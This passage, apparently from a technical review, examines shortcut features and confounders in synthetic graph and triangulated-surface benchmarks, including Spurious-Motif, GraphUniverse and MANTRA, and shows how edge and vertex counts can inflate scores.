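Every method does worst at $b=0.9$. The rises from 0.5 to 0.7 in the last two rows may be noise, because some results vary by more than five points between runs. All the scores at 0.9 are close to the 33% that a model would get from the base alone. If a model recognises the motif in a share $q$ of the test graphs and predicts from the base in the rest, its accuracy is $q+(1-q)/3$. At 44.2% accuracy, such a model would recognise the motif in only 16% of the graphs.

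Finding the right edges was not enough to classify graphs correctly. At $b=0.9$, self-reflection with GIN raised the probability of scoring a motif edge above a base edge from 72% to 80%, but accuracy stayed at 44%. Cai and colleagues had trained the second network, the classifier, on graphs whose bases predicted the label, and self-reflection doesn't retrain it.

The low accuracy at $b=0.5$ is harder to explain by the shortcut. The base indicates the correct label for only half of the training graphs, while the motif does so for all of them, yet no method in the table reaches 60%. Perhaps the motifs are hard for these methods to learn even without the shortcut. Training at $b=1/3$ would isolate that difficulty, but the experiment starts at 0.5.

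Ordinary training shows a clearer effect on a related benchmark. In *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information*, Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta (2025) used "Two-piece" graphs, in which the intended part also predicts the label imperfectly. They held the intended part's strength at 0.8 and varied the strength of the distracting part.

| Strength of the distractor | Ordinary training | GALA | RIG |
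|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 77.4 | 83.3 | 83.0 |
| 0.7 | 74.6 | 81.4 | 82.1 |
| 0.9 | 50.8 | 76.5 | 77.8 |

GALA and RIG, the latter developed by Halder and colleagues, are training methods meant to ignore the distractor. Ordinary training loses less than three points as the distractor's correlation with the label rises from 0.6 to 0.7, but almost 24 as it rises from 0.7 to 0.9 and the distractor becomes the better predictor. GALA and RIG lose far less, so the training data still contained the information needed for a better answer.

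Spurious-Motif controls the correlation between base and label, but not other confounders such as node and edge counts. A five-node house has six edges and two independent cycles, a plain cycle has one, and a tree has none. If a single edge joins the motif to a tree, the number of edges minus the number of nodes is therefore 0 for a cycle and 1 for a house, so a model can tell the two apart without locating either. Ladder and wheel bases contain cycles of their own, so there the two counts are enough only if the model also knows the size of the base. A model that did well on the test set would not have relied on the base to predict the label, but it might still be counting nodes and edges instead of locating the motif.

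### Varying several properties independently

Spurious-Motif has one adjustable parameter. Other generators have several, and their designers use them to study how a model's accuracy depends on each property of the data. In a *factorial design*, the designer chooses a few values for each property and generates a dataset for every combination. If degree is one of the properties, high-degree and low-degree graphs have the same mix of the other properties, so averaging over those properties isolates the effect of degree.

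*GraphWorld* (Palowitch, Mayer and colleagues, 2022) was an early large system of this kind, built by Google researchers. It drew the generator's settings at random from wide ranges instead of using a grid, and tested graph networks on more than a million small datasets for each of three tasks. For node classification, the generator divides the nodes into groups and makes edges within a group more or less likely than edges between groups. The settings include the ratio of these two probabilities, the spread of node degrees and the distance between the groups' typical node features. Palowitch and colleagues found that the ranking of models changes sharply outside the region that the standard benchmarks occupy, but not within it.

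Clustering, the property varied in Syn-CC, is hard to set without changing other properties. Aliakbarisani, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperbolic Benchmarking Unveils Network Topology-Feature Relationship in GNN Performance*, compared generators and found that GraphWorld controls clustering only indirectly. Their own generator places nodes and features on a circle, where nearby nodes tend to be connected and to share features. One parameter controls the amount of clustering by setting how strictly edges depend on distance. Another sets how closely class labels depend on position, starting from random labels.

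*GraphUniverse* (Van Langendonck, Miolane and colleagues, 2025) generates families of graphs, so models can be trained on some graphs and tested on others. GraphWorld had trained and tested models on parts of the same graph. In GraphUniverse, a fixed set of communities recurs across the graphs, and each community has typical node features, degree and links to the other communities. For each graph, the program draws the size, average degree, *homophily* (the share of edges that join nodes of the same community) and other settings from ranges the user chooses.

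One of these settings controls how much the communities differ in degree. The more they differ, the better a node's degree predicts its community, so the user can adjust the strength of the degree shortcut. Van Langendonck and colleagues checked the generator on 100 families with random settings. They measured the properties of the finished graphs and tested how well node features, degree and the neighbourhood each predicted the community. They also report that a model's results on the graph it trained on poorly predicted its results on new graphs.

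### The grid of the 2026 challenge

The Topological Deep Learning Challenge 2026 used GraphUniverse to compare networks programmed by many teams. The networks had to count triangles and assign each node to its community. Bernárdez and colleagues describe a grid with three levels of homophily (0 to 0.1, 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.9 to 1), two levels of average degree (1 to 2.5 and 4 to 5), and two shapes of degree distribution. In one shape, a few nodes have very many edges, and in the other the degrees are more even. Each network trained three times on each of the $3\times2\times2=12$ configurations.

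Homophily had the largest effect on finding communities. The average accuracy of ordinary graph networks rose from 30.9% at low homophily to 57.7% at high homophily. Networks that also operate on larger groups of nodes rose from 30.6% to 59.7%. Average degree mattered less, with accuracy rising from 39.9% to 44.9% for ordinary networks. Each of these averages covers the same mixture of the other settings, so a difference in degree can't explain the effect of homophily.

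However, even when the settings are independent, properties of the resulting graphs can be correlated. A graph with average degree $d$ and evenly spread edges has about $d^3/6$ triangles. If all the edges instead lie inside $k$ equal communities, each community is denser, and the total is about $k\,d^3/6$. With five communities, high homophily therefore produces roughly five times as many triangles.

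This affects the results for counting triangles, where the error of ordinary graph networks rose from 0.09 at low homophily to 1.43 at high homophily. The error measure is the average squared error divided by the total number of triangles. If every count became five times as large and the networks' relative accuracy stayed the same, the squared error would become 25 times as large and the measure five times as large. Part of the rise may thus come from the number of triangles rather than from any difficulty homophily causes.

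The realised average degree may also differ from the requested one. GraphUniverse adds edges to connect any graph that it generates in several pieces. A connected graph on $n$ nodes has at least $n-1$ edges, so its average degree is at least $2-2/n$. If the challenge kept this step, graphs with a target between 1 and about 2 must have more edges than the grid specified. The comparison between low and high degree would still work, but the low range would be narrower than labelled.

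### Choosing among existing datasets

Researchers limited to existing datasets need a way to tell which are worth using. Li and colleagues tried to predict a dataset's effectiveness from 26 simple features, without training any graph network. They divided each dataset into ten parts, fitted a regression on 70% of the parts and tested it on the rest. The correlations for the real datasets were between 0.80 and 0.89. But parts of the same dataset could appear in both the fitting and test sets, so the regression may have relied on patterns specific to those datasets. It would be fairer to test it on datasets entirely excluded from the fitting.

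The *graph label alignment* of Akula and colleagues consists of two scores. The structural score is the accuracy of simple classifiers on the 48 summary numbers, and the feature score is their accuracy on the average of the node features, without the edges. Both are partial-input audits and give rough lower estimates of nuisance-only accuracy, because stronger classifiers can score higher. On LETTER-HIGH, a dataset of small graphs with 15 classes, a wider set of classifiers raised the feature score by 21.5 points.

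Across 19 real datasets, the accuracy of GCN, a standard graph network, has a correlation of 0.94 with the structural score and 0.93 with the feature score. Akula and colleagues take this as evidence that the easily accessible signal explains much of why some benchmarks are easier than others.

The number of classes is a confounder in this comparison. Twelve of the datasets have two classes, while the others have between 4 and 100, and any method tends to score lower when there are more classes. The published figures for the two-class datasets alone give a correlation of 0.65 between the structural score and GCN's accuracy. Without the AIDS dataset, where both are above 98%, the correlation falls to 0.14. The corresponding figure for the feature score is 0.53, on only 11 datasets. The scores are still useful for a single dataset, as the accuracy a model has to beat before its use of the graph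 becomes interesting.

Akula and colleagues also summarise RINGS, a 2025 framework by Coupette and others that alters a dataset's edges or node features and measures how much a model's performance changes. If scrambling the edges makes no difference, the original edges do little to help the model on that dataset. The result depends on which model researchers choose, whereas the alignment scores can be computed without a graph network.

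A low alignment score can occur because the labels are noise or because they depend on how features and structure go together. To study the second case, Akula and colleagues built datasets called Twins. Each graph has 100 nodes and three types of node features, each on a third of the nodes. The types are placed at random in one class and according to the nodes' positions in the other, where, for instance, the most central nodes all have the same type. Each graph appears in both classes with the same edges and the same number of nodes of each type.

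Five kinds of network scored between 43% and 50% on the two-class version. Akula and colleagues suggest that the networks lose the connection between a node's position and its features when they combine all the nodes into one vector at the end.

On the same data, the structural alignment score is 27% and the feature alignment score is 25%, although a classifier with no useful information should be right about half the time. The likely cause is a random split that separates the twins, which can push scores below chance, as with other matched pairs. This could also have lowered the networks' scores, some of which are below 50%. Keeping both versions of each graph on the same side of the split should bring the two alignment scores back to about 50%, and would show whether the networks still fail.

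## Triangulated surfaces: learning topology or counting parts

Unlike the labels in most real graph datasets, the labels of triangulated surfaces follow an explicit rule, and part of that rule is counting. A *triangulation* describes a surface as a list of triangles that meet along their edges. The surfaces here are connected and *closed*, meaning finite and without boundary. Topologists treat two surfaces as the same shape, or *homeomorphic*, if a continuous map with a continuous inverse takes one to the other, so stretching or bending a surface doesn't change its shape. Every shape has infinitely many triangulations. For example, the four triangles of a tetrahedron and the twenty triangles of an icosahedron both describe a sphere, so a model that has learned topology should give them the same label.

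Topologists distinguish shapes partly by their holes, which the *Betti numbers* count. $\beta_0$ is the number of connected pieces, $\beta_1$ the number of independent loops that don't bound any region of the surface, and $\beta_2$ the number of enclosed cavities. A torus, the surface of a ring, has Betti numbers 1, 2 and 1. One loop runs around the ring and the other passes through the hole.

A triangulated surface is *orientable* if every triangle can be given a direction of travel around its edges, clockwise or anticlockwise, so that neighbouring triangles run in opposite directions along the edge they share. The sphere and the torus are orientable, but the projective plane and the Klein bottle aren't, because each contains a Möbius strip, a band with a half twist.

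An algorithm can test orientability by carrying a direction of rotation from triangle to triangle and looking for a contradiction. This is equivalent to a connectivity problem on a graph that contains two copies of every triangle, one for each direction, and joins the copies of neighbouring triangles whose directions agree. The surface is orientable exactly when this graph has two components instead of one.

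### The MANTRA dataset

*MANTRA* (Ballester, Röell and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from the mathematician Frank Lutz's catalogue of 43,138 triangulated surfaces and 250,359 triangulated three-dimensional manifolds, all with at most ten vertices. A three-dimensional manifold is the analogue of a surface one dimension up, and its triangulation consists of tetrahedra. A model receives no coordinates, only a list of which vertices form each triangle or tetrahedron. The tasks are to predict the Betti numbers, the shape and whether a surface is orientable.

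The experiment compared five networks that use only vertices and edges with seven that also use the triangles. Most of the second group extend message passing by giving edges and triangles their own vectors. On the full set of surfaces, the first group averaged an AUC of 0.50 for $\beta_1$ and 0.47 for the shape, which is no better than guessing. The second group averaged 0.68 and 0.69, and its two best networks reached 0.93 on $\beta_1$. Orientability was the hardest task, with averages of 0.50 for the first group and 0.56 for the second. Ballester and colleagues concluded that capturing topology requires networks that use more than the graph, although many of those networks also do poorly.

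The graph networks' only perfect result was 100% accuracy on $\beta_0$. Every manifold in the dataset is connected, so the label is always 1 and a model can score 100% by always answering 1. The score therefore doesn't support Ballester and colleagues' description of the result as detecting connectivity correctly.

They also tested the trained networks on *barycentric subdivisions*, which cut each triangle into six without changing the shape. The average accuracy of the graph networks on $\beta_0$ fell from 100% to 47%, although the correct answer was still always 1. Their outputs had evidently drifted away from 1 on the larger inputs. For predicting the shape, the average AUC of the networks that use triangles fell only from 0.66 to 0.60, but 0.66 was already not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

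### What the counts determine

Let $V$, $E$ and $F$ be the numbers of vertices, edges and triangles. The *Euler characteristic* is $\chi = V - E + F$, and it has the same value for every triangulation of a given shape. On a closed surface, each triangle has three edges and each edge belongs to two triangles, so $3F = 2E$. Substituting $F = 2E/3$ gives

$$\chi = V - \frac{E}{3}.$$

A graph network therefore receives all the information it needs to calculate $\chi$ without the triangles. The smallest triangulations of four shapes illustrate the formula.

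| Shape | $V$ | $E$ | $F$ | $V - E/3$ | Orientable | $\beta_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | yes | 0 |
| Projective plane | 6 | 15 | 10 | 1 | no | 0 |
| Torus | 7 | 21 | 14 | 0 | yes | 2 |
| Klein bottle | 8 | 24 | 16 | 0 | no | 1 |

The torus and the Klein bottle both have $\chi = 0$, so the Euler characteristic doesn't distinguish them. If triangulations of the two have the same number of vertices, they also have the same numbers of edges and triangles. Some pairs even share the same graph and differ only in which three-edge cycles are filled in as triangles. By a classical theorem, the Euler characteristic and orientability together determine the topology of any closed connected surface. Counting vertices, edges and triangles gives the Euler characteristic but doesn't, in general, determine orientability.

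The number of vertices also limits which shapes are possible. A graph on $V$ nodes has at most $V(V-1)/2$ edges, and a surface needs $3(V-\chi)$ of them, so

$$3(V-\chi) \le \frac{V(V-1)}{2}.$$

More complicated surfaces need more vertices, so a guesser can rule out many surfaces from a small vertex count alone. With four or five vertices, the only possible surface is the sphere. With ten, $\chi$ can be as low as $-5$.

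In MANTRA, however, 98% of the surfaces have exactly ten vertices, so the vertex count gives little information about most of them. The edge count is much more informative, because with ten vertices $E = 30 - 3\chi$. The published label distributions are enough to work out how many surfaces of each kind the dataset contains.

| $\chi$ | Edges at ten vertices | Orientable surfaces | Non-orientable surfaces |
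|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 306 | 0 |
| 1 | 27 | 0 | 1,364 |
| 0 | 30 | 2,229 | 4,655 |
| −1 | 33 | 0 | 11,917 |
| −2 | 36 | 865 | 13,694 |
| −3 | 39 | 0 | 7,052 |
| −4 | 42 | 20 | 1,022 |
| −5 | 45 | 0 | 14 |

The best guess from $\chi$ alone is "sphere" when $\chi = 2$ and the non-orientable shape otherwise. This rule identifies the shape correctly for 40,024 of the 43,138 surfaces, or 92.8%. It also gets orientability right 92.8% of the time, but always answering "non-orientable" gets 92.1%. So in this dataset, the counts are enough to identify the shape of nearly every surface, but they predict orientability only slightly better than always choosing the more common label.

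Given these figures, the graph networks' AUC of 0.50 on $\beta_1$ looks odd. The average degree of a ten-vertex surface is $6 - 0.6\chi$, and some of the networks received each node's degree as input. The signal was strong and easy to compute, but the networks didn't learn to use it. Ballester and colleagues trained for only six passes over the data, without tuning the settings for each network, and they name both as limitations. Their result is therefore weak evidence that graph networks can't do these tasks.

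### Counts in three dimensions

The Euler characteristic cannot distinguish between closed three-dimensional manifolds. For a triangulated one, $\chi = V - E + F - T$, where $T$ is the number of tetrahedra. Each tetrahedron has four faces and each face belongs to two tetrahedra, so $F = 2T$.

The tetrahedra around a vertex form a small ball, whose surface is a triangulated sphere with Euler characteristic 2. That sphere has one vertex for each edge at the original vertex, one edge for each triangle there, and one triangle for each tetrahedron. Adding up the Euler characteristics of these spheres over all vertices counts every edge twice, every triangle three times and every tetrahedron four times:

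$$2E - 3F + 4T = 2V.$$

With $F = 2T$, this becomes $V - E + T = 0$, so $\chi = V - E + 2T - T = 0$ for every closed three-dimensional manifold.

In a triangulation of a closed three-dimensional manifold, the numbers of vertices and edges determine the numbers of tetrahedra and triangles, since $T = E - V$ and $F = 2T$. But no formula in these numbers can identify the manifold's shape. Local changes can add a vertex, or add an edge without adding a vertex, while preserving the shape, so triangulations of two different shapes can be changed until their counts match. If the counts predict shape in some dataset, that is because of which triangulations the dataset contains.

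### When counting is a shortcut

Whether counting the parts of a triangulated surface is a shortcut depends on what the model counts and what the task is. The formula $V - E/3$ gives the Euler characteristic $\chi$ for every triangulation of every closed surface, however large. Computing it is exactly the task if the target is the Euler characteristic, and a legitimate first step if the target is the shape. But if the task is to decide whether the surface is orientable, $\chi$ is a nuisance feature. It settles the answer only when it is 2, where the surface must be orientable, or odd, where it must be non-orientable. At other values, it is informative only through the mixture of surfaces in the dataset.

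Counting edges alone is a shortcut even when the task is to find $\chi$. The rule "30 edges means $\chi = 0$" is right only for surfaces with ten vertices. A sphere with twelve vertices also has 30 edges, but its $\chi$ is 2. A dataset in which nearly all surfaces have ten vertices can't distinguish a model that learned this rule from one that computes $V - E/3$.

Changing the triangulation while keeping the shape can separate the two. The simplest change is a *stellar subdivision*, which places a new vertex inside a triangle and joins it to the three corners. This adds one vertex and three edges and replaces one triangle with three, so the Euler characteristic changes by $1 - 3 + 2 = 0$, as it must. A model that computes $V - E/3$ gives the same answer as before, because $1 - 3/3 = 0$, while a model that only counts edges changes its answer.

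### Larger and more balanced sets

Schmidt and colleagues built their 2026 benchmark around such changes. They first labelled every surface in MANTRA by its shape. The original dataset named only four shapes and left 80% of the surfaces unlabelled. They also dropped shapes with fewer than 100 triangulations, leaving nine classes in a set they call 2D-unbalanced. Its surfaces have up to 15 vertices. A later MANTRA release of 43,214 surfaces has the same maximum, but its median is still ten vertices, according to AHORN's *MANTRA 2-Manifolds* page.

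The 2D-balanced set has 22 classes of 2,500 triangulations each. Schmidt and colleagues filled the classes using *Pachner moves*, local changes that preserve the shape. Two of these moves are the stellar subdivision and its reverse. A third, the flip, takes two triangles that share an edge and replaces that edge with the other diagonal of the quadrilateral they form. Enough of these moves can turn any triangulation of a surface into any other triangulation of that surface.

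The program makes new shapes by taking *connected sums*. It removes one triangle from each of two surfaces and glues the surfaces together along the resulting holes. This merges three pairs of vertices and three pairs of edges and eliminates two triangles, so the Euler characteristic of the result is the sum of the original two characteristics minus 2. Gluing on a torus therefore lowers $\chi$ by 2, and gluing on a projective plane lowers it by 1.

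A third set, 3D-balanced, has nine classes of 5,000 three-dimensional manifolds each, which the program fills using only Pachner moves. In the original MANTRA, a model that always answered "sphere" would be right for 99.5% of the three-dimensional manifolds. The program also removes duplicates (triangulations that differ only in their vertex names), so copies of a training item can't appear in the test set.

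Balanced classes can still differ in how many parts their surfaces have. In the 2D-balanced set, with up to 20 vertices, the vertex count may predict the class better than in MANTRA, because surfaces with a very low $\chi$ need many vertices. Connected sums may also leave traces, as other edits do. Where two surfaces are glued together, the three shared edges form a cycle that isn't a triangle of the new surface, and shapes missing from the original catalogue come only from gluing.

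### The models and their scores before refinement

Schmidt and colleagues compared three graph networks with SCCNN and CWN, which pass messages between vertices, edges and triangles. The graph networks were GCN; RG-GCN, a version of GCN with gates that control the messages; and Graphormer, a transformer that uses the distances between nodes. Each network had at most 500,000 parameters and trained for up to 300 passes over the data, fifty times as many as in the 2024 experiment.

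A graph network can receive a triangulation in several forms. The simplest is the graph of its vertices and edges. The *dual graph* has one node per triangle, with an edge between triangles that share a side. The *Hasse diagram* has a node for every vertex, edge and triangle, and joins each to the parts of its boundary, so it contains all the information in the triangulation.

The nodes also need starting features. Degree alone doesn't help, because each triangle of a closed surface has three neighbours, so every node of the dual graph has degree 3. If degree is the only feature, message passing computes the same values at every node, and GCN and RG-GCN, which average over the nodes at the end, produce the same output for every surface. The most successful features came from the *moment curve*, which gives item number $i$ of $n$ the successive powers of $i/(n-1)$, five of them for a surface.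 These numbers distinguish the items, though they depend on an arbitrary numbering.

The table gives *balanced accuracy* (the average of the per-class accuracies), in percent, for each network's best combination of form and features. The "after" columns give results on test shapes in which every triangle or tetrahedron has undergone a stellar subdivision.

| Method | 2D-unbalanced | after | 2D-balanced | after | 3D-balanced | after |
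|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 96.5 | 12.9 | 96.2 | 20.4 | 89.9 | 15.9 |
| RG-GCN | 98.3 | 11.0 | 98.2 | 8.6 | 93.3 | 11.4 |
| Graphormer | 98.5 | 8.2 | 98.7 | 4.8 | 97.3 | 14.9 |
| SCCNN | 96.9 | 16.4 | 95.8 | 5.3 | 88.3 | 26.1 |
| CWN | 99.9 | 11.1 | 98.2 | 4.8 | 98.6 | 11.5 |
| Counts only | 77.8 | 77.8 | 68.2 | 68.2 | 82.4 | – |
| Chance | 11.1 | 11.1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 11.1 | 11.1 |

Before refinement, the graph networks do about as well as the other models, which contradicts the 2024 conclusion. Using the dual graph or the Hasse diagram, with suitable features and longer training, was enough to match them.

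For surfaces, "counts only" means using only the Euler characteristic, $\chi$. The nine classes of 2D-unbalanced have seven different values of $\chi$, because the torus has the same value as the Klein bottle, and the two-holed torus has the same value as a non-orientable surface. The best guesser gets one class right for each value, so it scores $7/9$, or 77.8%. Similarly, 68.2% is $15/22$, the score that would be expected if the 22 classes had 15 different values.

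All five networks beat this baseline by at least 18 points, so before refinement they did more than compute $\chi$. They must have separated most orientable surfaces from non-orientable ones with the same Euler characteristic. Adding the vertex count would help the baseline a little, since a torus can have seven vertices and a Klein bottle needs at least eight, but few surfaces in the unbalanced set are that small.

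The networks may have detected something close to orientability, or they may have relied on similarity to training examples. The catalogue contains every surface with up to ten vertices, and the split into training and test sets is random. Many test surfaces are therefore one flip away from several training surfaces with the same topology and the same counts. A network that labels each surface according to the training surfaces most similar to it could score very well without checking any orientation. Putting all triangulations within a few flips of each other on the same side of the split would test this.

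In three dimensions, the baseline is a random forest that receives the numbers of vertices, edges, triangles and tetrahedra. It scores 82.4% on nine equally common classes, although no formula in these numbers can identify the shape in general. These counts are the clearest confounder in the study. Their link to the classes may partly reflect a real constraint, since complicated manifolds need more parts, and may partly come from which triangulations Lutz collected and how the program added to them. CWN scores 98.6%, only about 16 points more than the counts can explain.

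### Refining the test shapes

Schmidt and colleagues then tested the trained networks on refined shapes, with 100 samples per class. In the *graded* version, the program applies stellar subdivisions one at a time until the triangulation reaches a chosen number of vertices, from 16 to 20 for the unbalanced set. Other versions subdivide 75% or all of the triangles at once, or apply a barycentric subdivision.

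At 16 vertices, one more than the largest training surface, accuracy on the unbalanced set had already fallen by more than half and was below the Euler baseline. It kept falling towards chance as the surfaces grew. CWN, the most accurate network before refinement, lost the most accuracy. When every triangle was subdivided, the best average for any combination of network, form and features was 31.2%, and that result varied by about 20 points between training runs.

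The balanced set gave no protection, although its training data already included shapes altered by Pachner moves. After barycentric subdivision, most scores were also close to chance. (With moment-curve features, SCCNN's published scores for the full stellar and barycentric subdivisions are identical in all three datasets, down to the standard deviations, which suggests a copying error. Its scores with random features differ.)

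Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the networks had enough capacity to exploit combinatorial artifacts of small triangulations and learned no topological information. They stress that the networks were less accurate than the Euler characteristic alone, which all of them could compute in principle. They recommend treating accuracy on a random split as a measure of combinatorial learning, and calling a model topological only if it stays accurate when the triangulations are refined.

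The networks can't have computed $V - E/3$ and used it correctly, since that would have given 77.8% at every level of refinement. The scores are weaker evidence about what the networks computed instead.

Simple rules based on counts would fail in different ways. Suppose a network learned the edge counts of ten-vertex surfaces, which range from 24 for a sphere to 42 for the most complicated class. At 16 vertices, a sphere has 42 edges by the formula $E = 48 - 3\chi$, and every other class has more. If the network assigned each surface to the class with the closest edge count, it would put them all in the most complicated class and score 11.1%.

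Average degree changes more slowly, because it is $6(1 - \chi/V)$. A network that assigned each 16-vertex surface to the class with the closest average degree at ten vertices would still get three of the nine classes right, or 33%. As the triangulations grow, every surface's average degree approaches 6, and the accuracy of this rule also falls towards chance.

The results fit this explanation fairly well. SCCNN and CWN, which had the largest drops, add up the vectors of all parts before they classify, so their totals grow with the size of the triangulation. GCN and RG-GCN average the vectors instead, and an RG-GCN on the graph of vertices and edges had the smallest drop. But nobody has tested whether the networks used edge counts or average degree, and such rules can't explain how they separated the torus from the Klein bottle before refinement.

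Size may also have caused the networks to fail. The graded test uses only triangulations larger than any in the training set, so that none repeats a training example. Every refined test item is therefore both subdivided and unusually large, and the experiment doesn't show which property made the networks fail. A network might have learned a sound procedure that works up to 15 vertices but fails on larger triangulations, as transformers fail on paths longer than their layers can follow.

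The moment-curve features add to the difficulty. They depend on $i/(n-1)$, so enlarging the triangulation changes the features of the old parts. If the numbering stays the same, vertex 5 has the value $5/9$ in a ten-vertex surface and $5/15$ after refinement to 16 vertices. But networks with random features or degrees also failed, so the moment-curve features can't be the whole explanation.

### Vertices of degree three

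The graded version gives every test shape the same number of vertices, which removes vertex count as a confounder. The counts of vertices, edges and faces still determine the Euler characteristic $\chi$, as they would in any version of the test. When the number of vertices is fixed, the edge count alone determines $\chi$, so a model trained on surfaces refined to 16 vertices could learn the edge-count shortcut again.

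Subdivision also leaves a trace in the vertex degrees. Each new vertex has degree 3 until a later subdivision splits one of the triangles around it. An eight-vertex surface needs eight insertions to reach 16 vertices, and a ten-vertex surface needs six. If each insertion falls in a different original triangle, the first surface ends up with eight new vertices of degree 3 and the second with six.

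Starting size, in turn, is related to shape. Of the 306 spheres in MANTRA, 73 have fewer than ten vertices, while the two-holed torus needs at least ten. Refining both shapes to 16 vertices replaces a difference in vertex count with a difference in the number of degree-3 vertices. The effect should be weak in the unbalanced set, where nearly all surfaces start with ten vertices. It could be much stronger in the balanced set, where shapes with $\chi = -12$ need at least 13 vertices.

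Full subdivision adds a new vertex inside every triangle. Each old vertex gains one edge for every triangle around it, so its degree doubles to at least 6, while each new vertex has degree 3. The number of degree-3 vertices therefore equals the number of triangles in the original surface. A ten-vertex surface has $20 - 2\chi$ triangles before subdivision, so this count determines $\chi$. The count is 16 for a sphere and 20 for a torus.

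Schmidt and colleagues don't report the number of degree-3 vertices in each class. The omission does little harm to their main result, because they trained on one set of triangulations and tested on another, and the scores were low. A confounder that makes a test easier can't explain low scores. The unusual vertices may have made the test harder by making the inputs unfamiliar, but the networks also failed on barycentric subdivisions, which suggests that these vertices weren't the main problem. Barycentric subdivision creates no vertices of degree 3 on a surface, because it doubles the degree of the old vertices and adds new ones of degree 4 on the edges and degree 6 in the triangles.

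The trace would matter if someone added refined triangulations to the training data, because the model might then score high on the refined test set by counting degree-3 vertices. One remedy is to follow the subdivisions with many random flips, which change the degrees but keep the topology and the numbers of vertices, edges and triangles. The classes would still differ in average degree, because average degree depends on the Euler characteristic.

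Orientability allows a stricter test, because a torus and a Klein bottle triangulated with the same number of vertices also have the same number of edges and triangles, and therefore the same average degree. After applying enough edge flips, a designer could pair triangulations of the two surfaces that also have the same list of degrees, so that a model would need more than counts or degrees to tell them apart.

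## How to work out what a score supports

One of the surface networks classified 99.9% of the unbalanced set correctly before refinement, but did no better than chance afterwards. An evaluator who has only the 99.9% score needs a way to estimate how much of it a shortcut could explain.

Suppose a shortcut is right on a share $a$ of the items, and a model applies the target function on a share $t$ of them and the shortcut on the rest. Its accuracy $s$ is then

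$$s = t + (1-t)\,a, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t=\frac{s-a}{1-a}.$$

For the edge-count rule on four-node graphs, $a$ is 0.9375, so a score of 97% gives $t = 0.52$. On matched pairs, where $a$ is 0.5, the same score gives $t = 0.94$.

The formula also gives the difference between scores with and without the image, $s - a = t(1-a)$. If we use the blind score of Brown and colleagues' trained video model as $a$, then $t$ was about 0.22 on the original VSI-Bench. With the same $t$, the fall in the blind score from 44.7 to 32.0 would widen the difference from 12.4 to about 15.2 points. The actual difference was 16.7, so the lower blind score could account for about two thirds of the widening.

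The formula assumes that the model applies the target function without error, that its choice of rule doesn't depend on whether the shortcut would be right, and that there is only one shortcut. The first assumption often fails. A model that always searches for a path but gets a random 3% of items wrong also scores 97%, and the formula would wrongly give it a $t$ of 0.52.

We can draw a weaker conclusion without any of these assumptions. Let $c$ be the model's accuracy on conflict items and $n$ its accuracy on all other items. Then $s = an + (1-a)c$, and since $n$ can't exceed 1, $c$ must be at least $(s-a)/(1-a)$. This is the formula for $t$, so $t$ is a lower bound on conflict-item accuracy. On the four-node graphs, a score of 97% is compatible with a conflict-item accuracy anywhere from 52% to 100%.

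### A second shortcut

Even perfect accuracy on conflict items doesn't show that a model applies the target function. A model that calls a four-node graph connected exactly when it has no isolated node is right on 95.3% of the graphs, which gives $t = 0.25$, although it never checks for a path. It is also right on every conflict item for the edge-count rule, because all of those graphs have an isolated node. In general, an unknown shortcut that is right on 97% of the items can account for a score of 97% by itself.

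Different models can also find different shortcuts in the same benchmark. Attimonelli, De Bellis and colleagues (2026), in *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?*, studied a task in which a model is given a photograph and a requested change, and has to find the matching image in a large collection. They gave eleven models only the photograph or only the text, and counted a query as solved if the right image was among the top ten results. On the CIRR benchmark, the most successful model solved 64.4% of the queries this way, and 83.6% were solved by at least one of the eleven. Some of the increase may come from having more attempts, but an audit with one model would have missed about a fifth of all the queries.

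### Conflict items on purpose

A random test contains few conflict items when the shortcut is good. With $a = 0.9375$, 1,000 items include about 62. If the model gets about half of them right, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{62}}\approx 0.12,$$

or 12 points either way. Estimating $t$ from the overall score is less precise still. The margin on 97% of 1,000 items is only about one point, but the formula divides it by 0.0625, which makes it 17 points.

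Conflict items need a separate score because they have little effect on the average. A model that gets all of them wrong and everything else right still scores 93.75%. A designer who generates 1,000 conflict items directly can measure accuracy on them to within about three points, whereas getting that many by random sampling would take 16,000 items.

The conflict items should differ from one another and include both labels. But the four conflict graphs in the four-node benchmark are the same graph with different node names, and all are disconnected, so a model that always answers "not connected" gets them all right. Larger graphs allow conflict items with both labels, such as long chains, which are connected despite having few edges, and graphs made of separate dense groups, which are disconnected despite having many.

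Filtering an existing dataset for conflict items is riskier than generating them. Attimonelli and colleagues removed every query that some model had solved from the photograph alone or the text alone, then had people check 4,741 of the rest. Only 35.6% were well formed. Most of the others were so vague that several images fitted the request equally well. Queries with faulty labels are hard to solve by any method, so a filter that removes solvable queries leaves a higher share of faulty ones. A generator computes the label from the target function, so it can produce difficult items without this problem.

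### Which test supports which claim

The tests below run roughly from the weakest claim to the strongest.

| Test | What a pass supports | What could still explain the pass |
|---|---|---|
| Score above nuisance-only accuracy | The model uses more than the listed features | A feature missing from the list |
| High accuracy on conflict items | The model doesn't depend on that shortcut | Another shortcut that is right on those items |
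| High accuracy on a second generator with the same target function | The model doesn't depend on correlations found only in the first generator | Correlations that both generators share |
| High accuracy on inputs larger than any in training | The model's rule also works beyond the training sizes | A shortcut that works at every size tested |

A model can pass a later test and still fail an earlier one. For example, if the generator keeps an edge probability of 1/2 as the graphs grow, almost all of them are connected, so always answering "connected" becomes more accurate. Each new test set therefore needs its own measurement of nuisance-only accuracy. A second generator is most useful if it removes or reverses the first one's correlations, because under any ordinary sampling method, graphs with more edges are more likely to be connected.

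Failure on conflict items that are no larger or more unusual than the training items is better evidence of a shortcut than failure on larger graphs, which may only reflect a size limit. For example, a two-layer transformer that correctly computes powers of the adjacency matrix still fails on paths longer than nine edges.

### Which algorithm the model runs

None of these tests can identify the algorithm. Breadth-first search and repeated multiplication of the adjacency matrix give the same answer on every graph, so correct answers can't distinguish them. Correct answers on a finite test set are also compatible with rules that fail on graphs outside it.

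Errors can reveal more than the score about how a network solves a task. If each layer extended the search by one edge, two layers would reach nodes two edges away and three layers would reach nodes three edges away. Ye and colleagues found limits of 9 edges for two layers and 27 for three, which is evidence against such a search and fits the matrix-power method.

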